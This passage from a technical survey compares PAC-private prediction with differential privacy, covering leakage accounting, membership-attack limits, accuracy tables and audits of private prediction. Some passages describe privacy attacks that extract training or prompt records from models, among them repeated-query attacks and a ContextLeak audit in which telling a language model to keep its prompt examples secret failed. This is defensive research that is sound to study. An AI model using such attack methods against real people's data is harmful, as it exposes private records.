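A single update usually changes the probabilities only slightly. Suppose half the models predict "ill" and half predict "healthy", the budget is 2^−8 nats, and the noisy output exactly matches the vector for "ill". The probability of each subset whose model predicted "ill" rises from 0.781% to 0.787%, and that of each other subset falls to 0.775%. But after many updates the amount of noise can change a great deal. For the attacker who had narrowed the secret down to subsets 17 and 40, the rule now sets the noise variance about 32 times as high as before. If the attacker sends an input on which only the predictions of ruled-out models differ from the rest, the rule adds almost no noise.

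The proof that the budgets now add starts from the chain rule. The information in the whole exchange is the sum of what each query and each answer adds, given everything before it. Each query adds nothing, because the attacker chooses it using only the history and knowledge unrelated to the secret. The owner's list matches the beliefs of an ideal attacker, since both start from the same prior and apply Bayes' rule to the same outputs. The noise in step 2 therefore limits the information in the next answer to at most b nats for every possible history. The average over histories is then also at most b, so the total after T answers is at most bT nats.

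The owner updates the list with the whole noisy vector, while users see only the winning class. The list therefore describes an attacker who sees more than any real user, and the bound also holds for real users by post-processing.

The sum bT counts the full b nats for every answer, although a unanimous answer reveals nothing about the secret subset. The proof would still hold if the owner counted only the non-unanimous answers. An attacker who can train the 128 models already knows which answers those are, so the count would reveal nothing more. *Residual-PAC Privacy* identifies another reason the sum can overstate the leakage. If each answer has more noise than its budget requires, it leaks less than its budget, and these differences accumulate when the budgets are added.

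Battiston and colleagues use the same tracking method in their database system. If the system releases d numbers at a budget of B nats each, the total leakage is at most dB nats, even when an analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous result.

### One secret, one history

The proof requires every answer that depends on the secret subset to use the same list of probabilities. It still holds if several users pool their answers, because the list already accounts for all of those answers. An owner who runs the service on several computers has to keep the list synchronised between them, or the noise will be wrong for users whose earlier answers came from a different computer.

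The proof also depends on the earlier assumption that an attacker learns about the subset only from the answers. Publishing the secret model's exact accuracy on a public test set would probably violate that assumption, because an attacker could compare it with the accuracy of each of the 128 models.

Suppose a hospital uses one secret subset for two services, a symptom checker and a triage tool, and each keeps its own list. If nobody uses one service's answers to choose queries for the other, the two totals add, by the rule for independent answers. But an attacker could learn from the symptom checker which subsets are likely and then send the triage tool an input that separates them. The triage tool would add noise suited to the attacker's earlier beliefs, so its answers could reveal more than their budget, as in the example with subsets 17 and 40.

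The hospital could use the same secret subset for both services or draw a separate one for each. Separate subsets create a smaller version of the problem with drawing a new subset for every query. A record has a 75% chance of being in at least one of two subsets and a 99.9% chance of being in at least one of ten.

Differential privacy does not have this problem. Steinke points out that separate organisations holding data on the same people do not need to coordinate. Their values of ε add up whatever each of them publishes and whatever an attacker asks, because the definition compares fixed datasets and does not depend on anyone's beliefs. For a patient whose records are spread across several hospitals and insurers, this may matter more than a lower total ε at any one of them.

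### The arithmetic of a million queries

The earlier figures for a million answers at 2^−32 nats each follow from simple addition: the total is 1,000,000 × 2^−32 = 0.000233 nats, which limits membership attacks to a success rate of 51.08%. Zhu and colleagues calculate the limits for other budgets and numbers of queries:

| Budget per answer (nats) | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries | Queries until the limit matches ε = 1 |
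|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−8 | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 28 |
| 2^−16 | 52.8% | 76.9% | 100% | 7,000 |
| 2^−24 | 50.17% | 51.73% | 67.09% | 2 million |
| 2^−32 | 50.01% | 50.11% | 51.08% | 477 million |

Mutual information grows in proportion to the number of queries, while ε grows only as its square root. This difference comes from the units in which leakage is measured, and doesn't mean that differential privacy copes better with many queries. Zhu and colleagues note that the parameters of Rényi and concentrated differential privacy also add linearly, and that the square root appears only when they are converted to ε and δ.

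With a mutual-information budget of b nats per answer, T answers let an attacker's success rate exceed 50% by at most about √(bT/2). With differentially private Gaussian noise, the corresponding maximum is about 0.2 · S√T/σ. Both limits grow as √T, so an owner who wants to answer four times as many queries under the same limit has to double the standard deviation of the noise in either case.

The two methods differ in which answers receive noise. In a two-class service that votes among 250 models trained on separate parts of the data, differential privacy adds noise that depends only on the number of queries and the sensitivity, so even a unanimous vote gets all of it. The 128-subset predictor adds no noise to a unanimous answer and a great deal to a contested one. The table shows how often the released answer matches the unanimous choice of the 250 models, or the answer of the secret model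 among the 128. These figures are calculated from the noise rules, and the last two columns use a total of 0.111 nats.

| Queries | DP, all agree, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 | DP, all agree, attack limit 73.1% | PAC, all agree | PAC, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 60.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.1% | 93.8% | 100% | 51.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 51.3% | 56.1% | 100% | 50.1% |

The two columns for differential privacy differ because Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 protects better than those parameters indicate. An attacker can be right at most 55.3% of the time against this noise, while the parameters imply a limit of about 73.1%. If the owner needs only the 73.1% limit, the noise can be about 4.6 times smaller, so the service can answer about 21 times as many queries with the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues used exact Gaussian accounting for their voting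 baseline but still required it to satisfy ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, while PAC privacy had to meet only the 73.1% limit. Their comparison therefore overstates how quickly private voting fails. Even with the smaller noise, a unanimous vote of 250 models is close to a coin toss after a million queries.

### Measured leakage

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could learn in practice. Because their attacker can train all 128 models, the best way to judge membership from a set of answers is known exactly. The attacker updates each subset's probability as the owner does, adds up the probabilities of the subsets that contain the record, and declares the record a member if the sum exceeds 1/2. The researchers tested this rule 1,000 times against models trained on CIFAR-10, with up to a million queries drawn at random from the pool.

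The attack's measured success rates were far below the limits. At 2^−12 nats per answer, the limit no longer rules out perfect accuracy after about 2,800 queries, but the attack needed around 600,000 to identify members almost perfectly. At 2^−20 nats per answer, a million queries can leak up to 0.95 nats. That is more than the 0.693 nats in a fair coin flip, so the limit again doesn't rule out perfect accuracy, but the attack was right only 52.49% of the time.

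These results do not show that 2^−20 nats is a safe budget. The rule makes the best use of the answers, but the attacker did not choose the best queries. Most images in the pool probably get the same label from nearly every model, so those labels reveal almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues say that finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, and that adversarial examples might work better as queries than images from the pool.

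A good sequence is easy to find for a record like Alice's in the earlier example, where the 64 models trained on it predict "ill" and the other 64 predict "healthy". An attacker can submit her symptoms a million times and count the answers. The last column below is calculated from the noise rule for a two-class service, with the noise at its starting level. The other figures are for a million queries in the study.

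| Budget per answer (nats) | Limit | Measured on CIFAR-10 | One contested query, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−16 | 100% | 64.86% | over 99.9% |
| 2^−20 | 100% | 52.49% | 86.5% |
| 2^−24 | 67.09% | 50.47% | 60.9% |
| 2^−28 | 54.31% | 50.00% | 52.7% |
| 2^−32 | 51.08% | 49.85% | 50.7% |

The attack comes close to the limit for such a record at the smaller budgets. The measured figures are averages over every record in the pool, including the many that hardly affect any model, so an owner should base the budget on the limit.

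Researchers have found that leakage under differential privacy also depends on the choice of queries. They measure this dependence with audits. An audit attacks a system with and without a chosen record in its data and converts the attack's success rate into a lower bound on ε. If an attack correctly reports the record in 50% of the runs that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others, then with δ = 0 the true ε is at least ln(50/5) ≈ 2.3.

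In *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024), Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues carried out the first audits of private prediction. They tested PATE and three related methods against two attackers, one who repeats a single query and one who can send only ordinary queries. A long series of labels has too many possible outcomes to analyse directly, so they measured the leakage from each query separately. They used the Rényi divergence because adding up lower bounds on ε would not give a valid result. Each answer leaks so little that measuring one query took about 100 million trials, so they simulated the models' votes instead of retraining the models each time.

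Repeated queries leaked far more than ordinary ones. With ordinary queries, PATE leaked a negligible amount, even when the attacker had planted a mislabelled record in the training data. This is partly because the models agree on most ordinary inputs, and partly because a single planted record rarely changes a model's vote on many different inputs.

The design of the voters also affected the leakage. In PromptPATE, each voter is a language model with a single private example in its prompt, so an attacker can reliably change one vote by changing that example, and the leakage came close to the theoretical maximum. PATE divides its records among the models at random, which makes the effect of one record less predictable.

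Chadha and colleagues suggest storing each answer and returning the same one when a query is repeated. An attacker learns nothing new from a repeated answer, so this would stop the simplest attacks, including the repeated query about Alice. An attacker could still try altering the input slightly each time, so the owner would need a budget that covers every distinct query.

Newer audits of language models come closer to the claimed bounds. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a distinctive string, such as random hexadecimal characters, among the private examples in a prompt and then asked the model whether it was there. They used an artificial record because audits with typical examples can miss the leakage from a rare one. Leakage from the differentially private methods rose steadily with the claimed ε. Merely instructing the model to keep the examples secret failed as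 a defence.

In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) made such audits more precise by separating the language model from the noise. At its lowest randomness setting, a model gives nearly the same output every time, so they recorded 10,000 outputs without noise and simulated 400,000 noisy answers from them. For private voting on the topics of news articles, with an attacker who saw only the final label, the measured ε was 0.94 against a claimed 1, and 3.93 against a claimed 4. For a single well-chosen query, the differential-privacy bound is therefore close to what an attacker can extract.

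Some measured values of ε were higher than the claimed ones, so those guarantees were false. At a claimed ε of 16, the standard formula for Gaussian noise given earlier adds too little noise, and Xia and colleagues measured 17.3. A method that averages numerical representations of text used the wrong sensitivity when all the private examples were in one group, and its measured ε was about 1.5 against a claimed 1. Xia and colleagues also deliberately introduced a common programming mistake, passing the variance of the noise to a function that expects the standard deviation. At a claimed ε of 8, the measured value was then 9.6. At small values of ε the same mistake adds too much noise, so tests run only at those values would not detect a privacy violation.

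An audit that finds no violation is weaker evidence than one that finds a violation. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) point out in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* that a lower bound on leakage needs few assumptions, whereas an upper bound needs extra assumptions about how the privacy loss is distributed. Without those extra assumptions, a finite number of trials cannot rule out a rare output that reveals far more than any the auditor saw.

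## What each guarantee costs in accuracy and computation

In 2020, private training looked like the better choice even for an owner who released only a model's predictions. Van der Maaten ran the first experiments on the question that year, comparing three methods that protect a model's weights with two that protect its predictions. One of the prediction methods added noise to each prediction in proportion to its sensitivity. The other, from Dwork and Feldman, split the data, trained a model on each part, and combined the models' votes.

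The first tests used linear models that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with 256 models in the vote. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the most accurate method for up to about 80 queries. Beyond that, a form of private training that adds a random term to the loss was more accurate. With δ = 0.00001, that form of training and DP-SGD were at least as accurate as voting for any number of queries. Adding noise to single predictions gave poor results throughout.

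The CIFAR-10 experiments used 16 voters and a small neural network that reached 86.6% accuracy without privacy. At ε = 1, DP-SGD became more accurate than voting after about five queries. Even at ε = 5, the better method fell at least 30% short of the unprotected network. Van der Maaten suspected that voting did badly mainly because of crude privacy accounting, in which the privacy loss grew with the number of queries or its square root, however well the voters agreed.

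### Accuracy at a very small budget

PAC privacy, which was developed after 2020, directly reduces the noise when predictions agree more. Zhu and colleagues tested their 128-subset predictor on six standard datasets, using decision trees for tables, a network with 36.5 million weights for images and a small language model for texts. They trained all the models from scratch and averaged the accuracy over 1,000 trials.

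| Dataset | Task | Whole pool, no privacy | Secret half, no noise | Secret half, 2^−32 nats per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | Income above $50,000 or not | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% |
| Bank Marketing | Client accepts an offer or not | 91.98% | 91.69% | 90.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
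| IMDb Reviews | Favourable or unfavourable | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |
| AG News | 4 topics | 91.61% | 90.44% | 79.25% |

Training on half the pool lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on every dataset except CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. The noise lowers accuracy by more, from 1.3 points on the census data to 21.7 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an owner can use the loss from halving the data to predict the loss from noise, since both depend on how much a model's predictions change with its training records. This fits Sridhar and colleagues' view that stable algorithms need less noise. The six datasets follow the pattern only roughly. For example, accuracy falls less on AG News than on CIFAR-10 when the data is halved, but more when noise is added.

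The results for the two tables look better than they are. About 89% of the clients in the bank data declined the offer, so a program that always answered "no" would be right that often. The unprotected model is about 3 percentage points more accurate than that, and the noise removes roughly half of this gain.

Zhu and colleagues ran split-and-vote prediction on the same datasets, using the best number of voters between 25 and 500 without counting that choice as a privacy loss. As the number of queries grew, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing on all six datasets. As explained earlier, their calibration makes this happen sooner than it should, but voting with a fixed amount of noise would eventually fall to the same accuracy. They left out PATE's finer privacy analysis because its guarantee depends on the data. That version of voting would have been the most informative comparison,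 because it also benefits from agreement among the voters.

### Why the accuracy stops falling

Accuracy soon stops falling as the budget per answer shrinks. The soft-label columns show the results when the owner adds noise to the models' class probabilities and releases the class with the highest noisy score.

| Budget per answer (nats) | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-10, soft labels | IMDb, hard labels | IMDb, soft labels |
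|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.80% | 95.80% | 85.13% | 85.13% |
| 2^−4 | 95.71% | 95.79% | 85.13% | 85.12% |
| 2^−8 | 93.52% | 93.80% | 84.46% | 84.69% |
| 2^−12 | 88.35% | 45.73% | 74.26% | 71.91% |
| 2^−16 | 87.90% | 35.86% | 69.32% | 55.07% |
| 2^−32 | 87.79% | 33.41% | 69.10% | 50.04% |

With hard labels, reducing the budget a millionfold, from 2^−12 to 2^−32 nats, lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.6 points. The owner can also give 477 million answers instead of 454 before the attack ceiling matches that of ε = 1, and so has little reason to stop at 2^−12.

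The accuracy levels off because, as in the earlier two-class example, unanimous answers need no noise at any budget, and contested answers are already close to random at a budget of 2^−16 nats.

The plateau also gives a minimum for how often the models all agree. When the noise is far larger than the scores, reversing its sign would turn the winning class into a losing one, so no class can win more than about half the time on a query where the models disagree. Any accuracy above 50% must come from queries where they all agree. By this calculation, all 128 models agree on at least 75% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 38% of the IMDb reviews and 12% of the CIFAR-100 images.

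Suppose every unanimous label on IMDb is correct. Then 38% of the reviews get a correct answer, and the other 62%, the contested ones, get a random answer that is right half the time. Without noise, the secret model would have been right on about 76% of the contested reviews, so the noise destroys much useful information.

With more than two classes, the outcome depends on where the dissenting votes go. The noise rule adds no noise to any class that no model chose. If 127 models answer "cat" and one answers "dog", the service picks one of these two more or less at random and never answers "ship". If 126 answer "cat", one answers "dog" and one answers "fox", the noise rule implies that "cat" wins only about 37% of the time. More classes give the models more ways to disagree, which helps explain the large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

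Zhang and Vorobeychik's less wasteful noise could recover some of the accuracy lost at budgets such as 2^−8 nats, but it is unlikely to raise the plateau.

### More subsets and harder cases

Using more than 128 subsets would probably lower the plateau, because a single dissenting model is enough to make an answer nearly random. If each model independently had a 0.1% chance of dissenting on an input, all of them would agree 98.4% of the time with 16 models, 88% with 128, and 36% with 1,024. Real models do not make mistakes independently, so these percentages only illustrate that full agreement becomes less likely as the number of models grows.

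An owner could raise accuracy by using fewer subsets, but this weakens the protection against other attacks. With 16 subsets, a blind guess at the secret one is right 6.25% of the time, compared with 0.78% for 128, and an attacker who knows whether a few people's records were in the secret subset could identify it before sending a query. Zhu and colleagues note that fewer subsets might be enough against realistic attackers, who would not know the list of subsets, but kept 128 to be cautious.

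Average accuracy also doesn't show who gets the random answers. They go to people whose cases the models disagree on, which are likely to be hard or unusual. For example, a new patient with Alice's rare symptoms would get a coin toss if the 64 models trained on Alice's record disagreed with the rest. Such patients belong to the rare sub-groups for which, as Feldman showed, an accurate model has to memorise individual records. DP-SGD is also likely to do badly on them, because clipping and noise limit what a model can learn from any one record.

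A hospital could reduce the harm by refusing to answer contested queries. This would not weaken the guarantee about the secret subset, because it already assumes that the attacker knows which queries divide the models. But the service would refuse up to 62% of queries on a task like IMDb. A refusal could also reveal that someone with an unusual record is in the pool, just as an unexpected answer of "ill" did in Alice's case.

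### Why soft labels fail

At 2^−8 nats, soft labels are about as accurate as hard labels, and often slightly more accurate. At 2^−32 nats, on all three two-class tasks, soft labels are no better than guessing. Models that agree on a class still disagree slightly about its probability, and the noise has to hide those differences.

Suppose all 128 models give "ill" a probability close to 99%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The scores for "ill" and "healthy" then differ by about 0.98. At a budget of 2^−8 nats, the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.023, so "ill" always scores higher. At 2^−32 nats the standard deviation is 93, and "ill" scores higher 50.4% of the time. If the models had returned hard labels, the labels would all have been "ill" and needed no noise.

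The owner therefore has to turn each model's probabilities into a label before adding noise, which loses information for a doctor who needs a risk estimate. The owner could instead round each probability, for example to the nearest 10%, so that answers need no noise when all the models round to the same value. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and answers for patients whose probabilities are near a rounding boundary would still get heavy noise.

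### Private training on the same task

The plateau is well above the best accuracies that Zhu and colleagues cite for DP-SGD without public data, which are 72.32% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 43.33% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3. Their own predictor reaches 87.79% on CIFAR-10 and 56.11% on CIFAR-100.

Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) narrow the gap in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reporting 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, also without public data. Their method protects only the inputs, such as X-ray images, and treats the labels as public, so it would not suit a clinic that has to keep its diagnoses secret. The method adds noise to the class probabilities before computing the loss, but the step that turns the loss into new weights uses the private input again. An owner who wants to publish the weights should check that the privacy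 proof covers this second use.

Public data make a larger difference. A network trained first on ImageNet and then privately on CIFAR-10 reaches 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) found that this success does not carry over to medical images. At ε = 1, networks with the same public training reached an area under the curve (AUC) of about 79% on chest X-rays and about 70% on photographs of the retina. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%.

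CIFAR-10 is an easy case for public data because it shows everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues report a score of 99.75% for a public model that had not trained on any CIFAR-10 images. That model reveals nothing about the CIFAR-10 training set, so a private method that scores lower is of no practical use for this task. The same model had an AUC of only 59% on the X-rays and 51% on the retinal photographs, so CIFAR-10 results that rely on public images are weak evidence for a hospital. The PAC-private results did not use public images, but they do not include medical images either.

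### How fair the comparison is

The comparison between 87.79% and 72.32% favours PAC privacy because it matches the two guarantees only by the average success of membership attacks. It leaves out the stronger limits that differential privacy places on rare outputs and on revealing who is in the pool.

The comparison is uneven even on average attack success. As calculated earlier, Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 limits attack success to 55.3%, far below the nominal ceiling of 73.1%. An owner who needs only the 73.1% ceiling could train at an ε of about 5.6, assuming that the combined noise of many DP-SGD steps acts like Gaussian noise added once. Accuracy would then probably be closer to 80% than to 72%. Rao and colleagues report 78.37% as the best earlier result at ε = 4, though that method also protected only the inputs.

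DP-SGD has the advantage of training on every record, while the figure of 87.79% already includes the accuracy lost by training on only half. But the attack ceiling for the PAC predictor is stricter than either ceiling for DP-SGD, even after a million answers at 2^−32 nats each. PAC privacy also lets the owner choose any training method. Mokhtari and colleagues explain that DP-SGD rules out batch normalisation, a standard technique, because it mixes information from all the records in a batch and so leaves no limit on the effect of any one record.

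PAC-private prediction is therefore probably more accurate for an owner who accepts its weaker guarantee, but by less than the 15 points in the headline comparison, and only until the budget runs out.

### A floor under DP-SGD's noise

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that some of DP-SGD's noise is unavoidable under the standard assumptions about the attacker. Let σ be the noise multiplier, the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping limit, and let M be the number of updates in one pass over the data. At least one of these statements must then be true:

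σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

attacker's advantage ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

The paper expresses the second statement as a distance between two curves, which converts into the advantage defined earlier. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, M is 390, so either σ is at least 0.29 or the best attacker can be right at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses a simple attack:

1. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows what all the other records contributed to it. Subtracting their contribution leaves one number per update, measured in standard deviations of the noise.
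2. If the target's record is absent, all M numbers are pure noise. If it is present, the batch that contains it has a number shifted upwards by 1/σ.
3. The largest of M pure-noise numbers is typically no more than about √(2 ln M), or 3.5 when M is 390. If 1/σ is larger than that, the shifted number tends to stand out, so the attacker only has to check whether the largest number is unusually large.

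The floor falls very slowly as the dataset grows. It is still 0.17 for 23 million updates, which is about one pass over 5.8 billion images in batches of 256.

Ertan and van Dijk then trained models with noise exactly at the floor. On CIFAR-10, this noise lowered accuracy after 25 passes from 82.2% to 43.4%. On AG News, it lowered a larger text model's accuracy from 91.4% to 82.6%. Noise at the floor still does not guarantee good privacy, since standard accounting gives an ε far above 10 for realistic training with many passes.

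DP-SGD can exceed these accuracy figures. The result of 72.32% at ε = 1 is far more accurate, even with a much stricter guarantee. One reason is that DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size. With batches of 4,096 images, the theorem's floor on the noise multiplier rises to 0.45, but the noise in the average gradient is about 20 times smaller than with batches of 128. Ertan and van Dijk also put DP-SGD at a disadvantage by choosing most of their training settings for runs without noise.

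The theorem covers a single pass and assumes that some record's gradient can reach the clipping limit. It also holds when each record enters each batch at random, but the minimum advantage falls to about 63% of its value. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (Ertan, 2026) gives a tight analysis for σ of at least √(3/ln M), which is 0.71 in the CIFAR-10 example. Neither result settles what happens when σ is between 0.29 and 0.71.

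Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD itself. If a model's owner keeps the weights private, an attacker sees none of the updates, but the standard analysis of DP-SGD does not account for this. The owner therefore loses accuracy to protect against an attacker who may not exist.

### A publishable model from protected answers

An owner can also use protected answers to train a model that is safe to publish, as PATE does under differential privacy. Zhu and colleagues did this with 210,000 ImageNet pictures from a public collection called CINIC-10:

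1. They sent every picture to the predictor for CIFAR-10, at 2^−32 nats per answer.
2. They kept a label only if the noisy scores fitted it much better than any other label. This test accepts a label that the noise has changed at most 1% of the time.
3. They trained a new model, the student, on the remaining pictures and labels.

At this budget, the scores for contested pictures are almost pure noise, so the test keeps nearly all the unanimous labels and few others. Only 58.66% of the original answers were correct, because the ImageNet pictures differ from those in CIFAR-10. The test kept about 84,000 labels, or 40%, and more than 95% of these were correct.

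The student reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4 percentage points more than the predictor that labelled its training data. It can do better because the predictor labels contested pictures at random, while the student must give each one a definite label based on what it learned from the clear cases. Membership attacks using the 210,000 answers succeed at most 50.49% of the time. As with PATE's student, publishing or using the model does not add to the leakage.

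An owner therefore has less reason to choose between protected weights and protected answers at the outset, because they could start with a prediction service and later replace it with a student model. The student is still less accurate than DP-SGD, which achieves 94.7% with ImageNet at ε = 1, but the PAC-private method has a much lower upper bound on average attack success and does not need labels for the public images.

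However, suitable public inputs may be hard to find. The pictures from CINIC-10 all show one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so someone had already done part of the sorting. Zhu and colleagues knew of no similar collection for their other five datasets. The number of inputs also matters, since the student reached only 64.01% accuracy with 5,000 pictures instead of 210,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an owner could use customers' queries instead, but the guarantee would not protect the customers.

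The student's guarantee, like the predictor's, does not hide who is in the pool. A record like Alice's can affect the student only if it changes the label of some public input. This is probably rare, but the PAC guarantee does not rule it out, and an owner cannot take back published weights.

### Computing costs

PAC-private prediction needs far more computation than an ordinary service. The owner trains 128 models, each on half the pool, which takes about 64 times as much computation as training one model on the whole pool for the same number of passes. The image models have 4.7 billion weights in total. Every query must go through all 128 models.

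Users need not wait much longer, because the models can run in parallel and the noise calculation is fast when there are few classes. But the owner must still run 128 models for each query. Split-and-vote prediction has a similar problem. Van der Maaten notes that the computation it needs for both training and answering grows in proportion to the number of models.

DP-SGD takes a lot of computation during training because it computes a separate gradient for every record. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists an ImageNet run that used 32 H100 processors for four days and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. The best published result it cites for that task is 39.2%. After training, each prediction takes only one model run.

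Answering a million queries takes a million model runs with DP-SGD and 128 million with the PAC-private predictor. Using the PAC-private predictor to label 210,000 public images for a student model takes about 27 million runs, after which the student answers each query with one run. If the owner has suitable public inputs and many users, the saved computation alone may therefore justify training a student.
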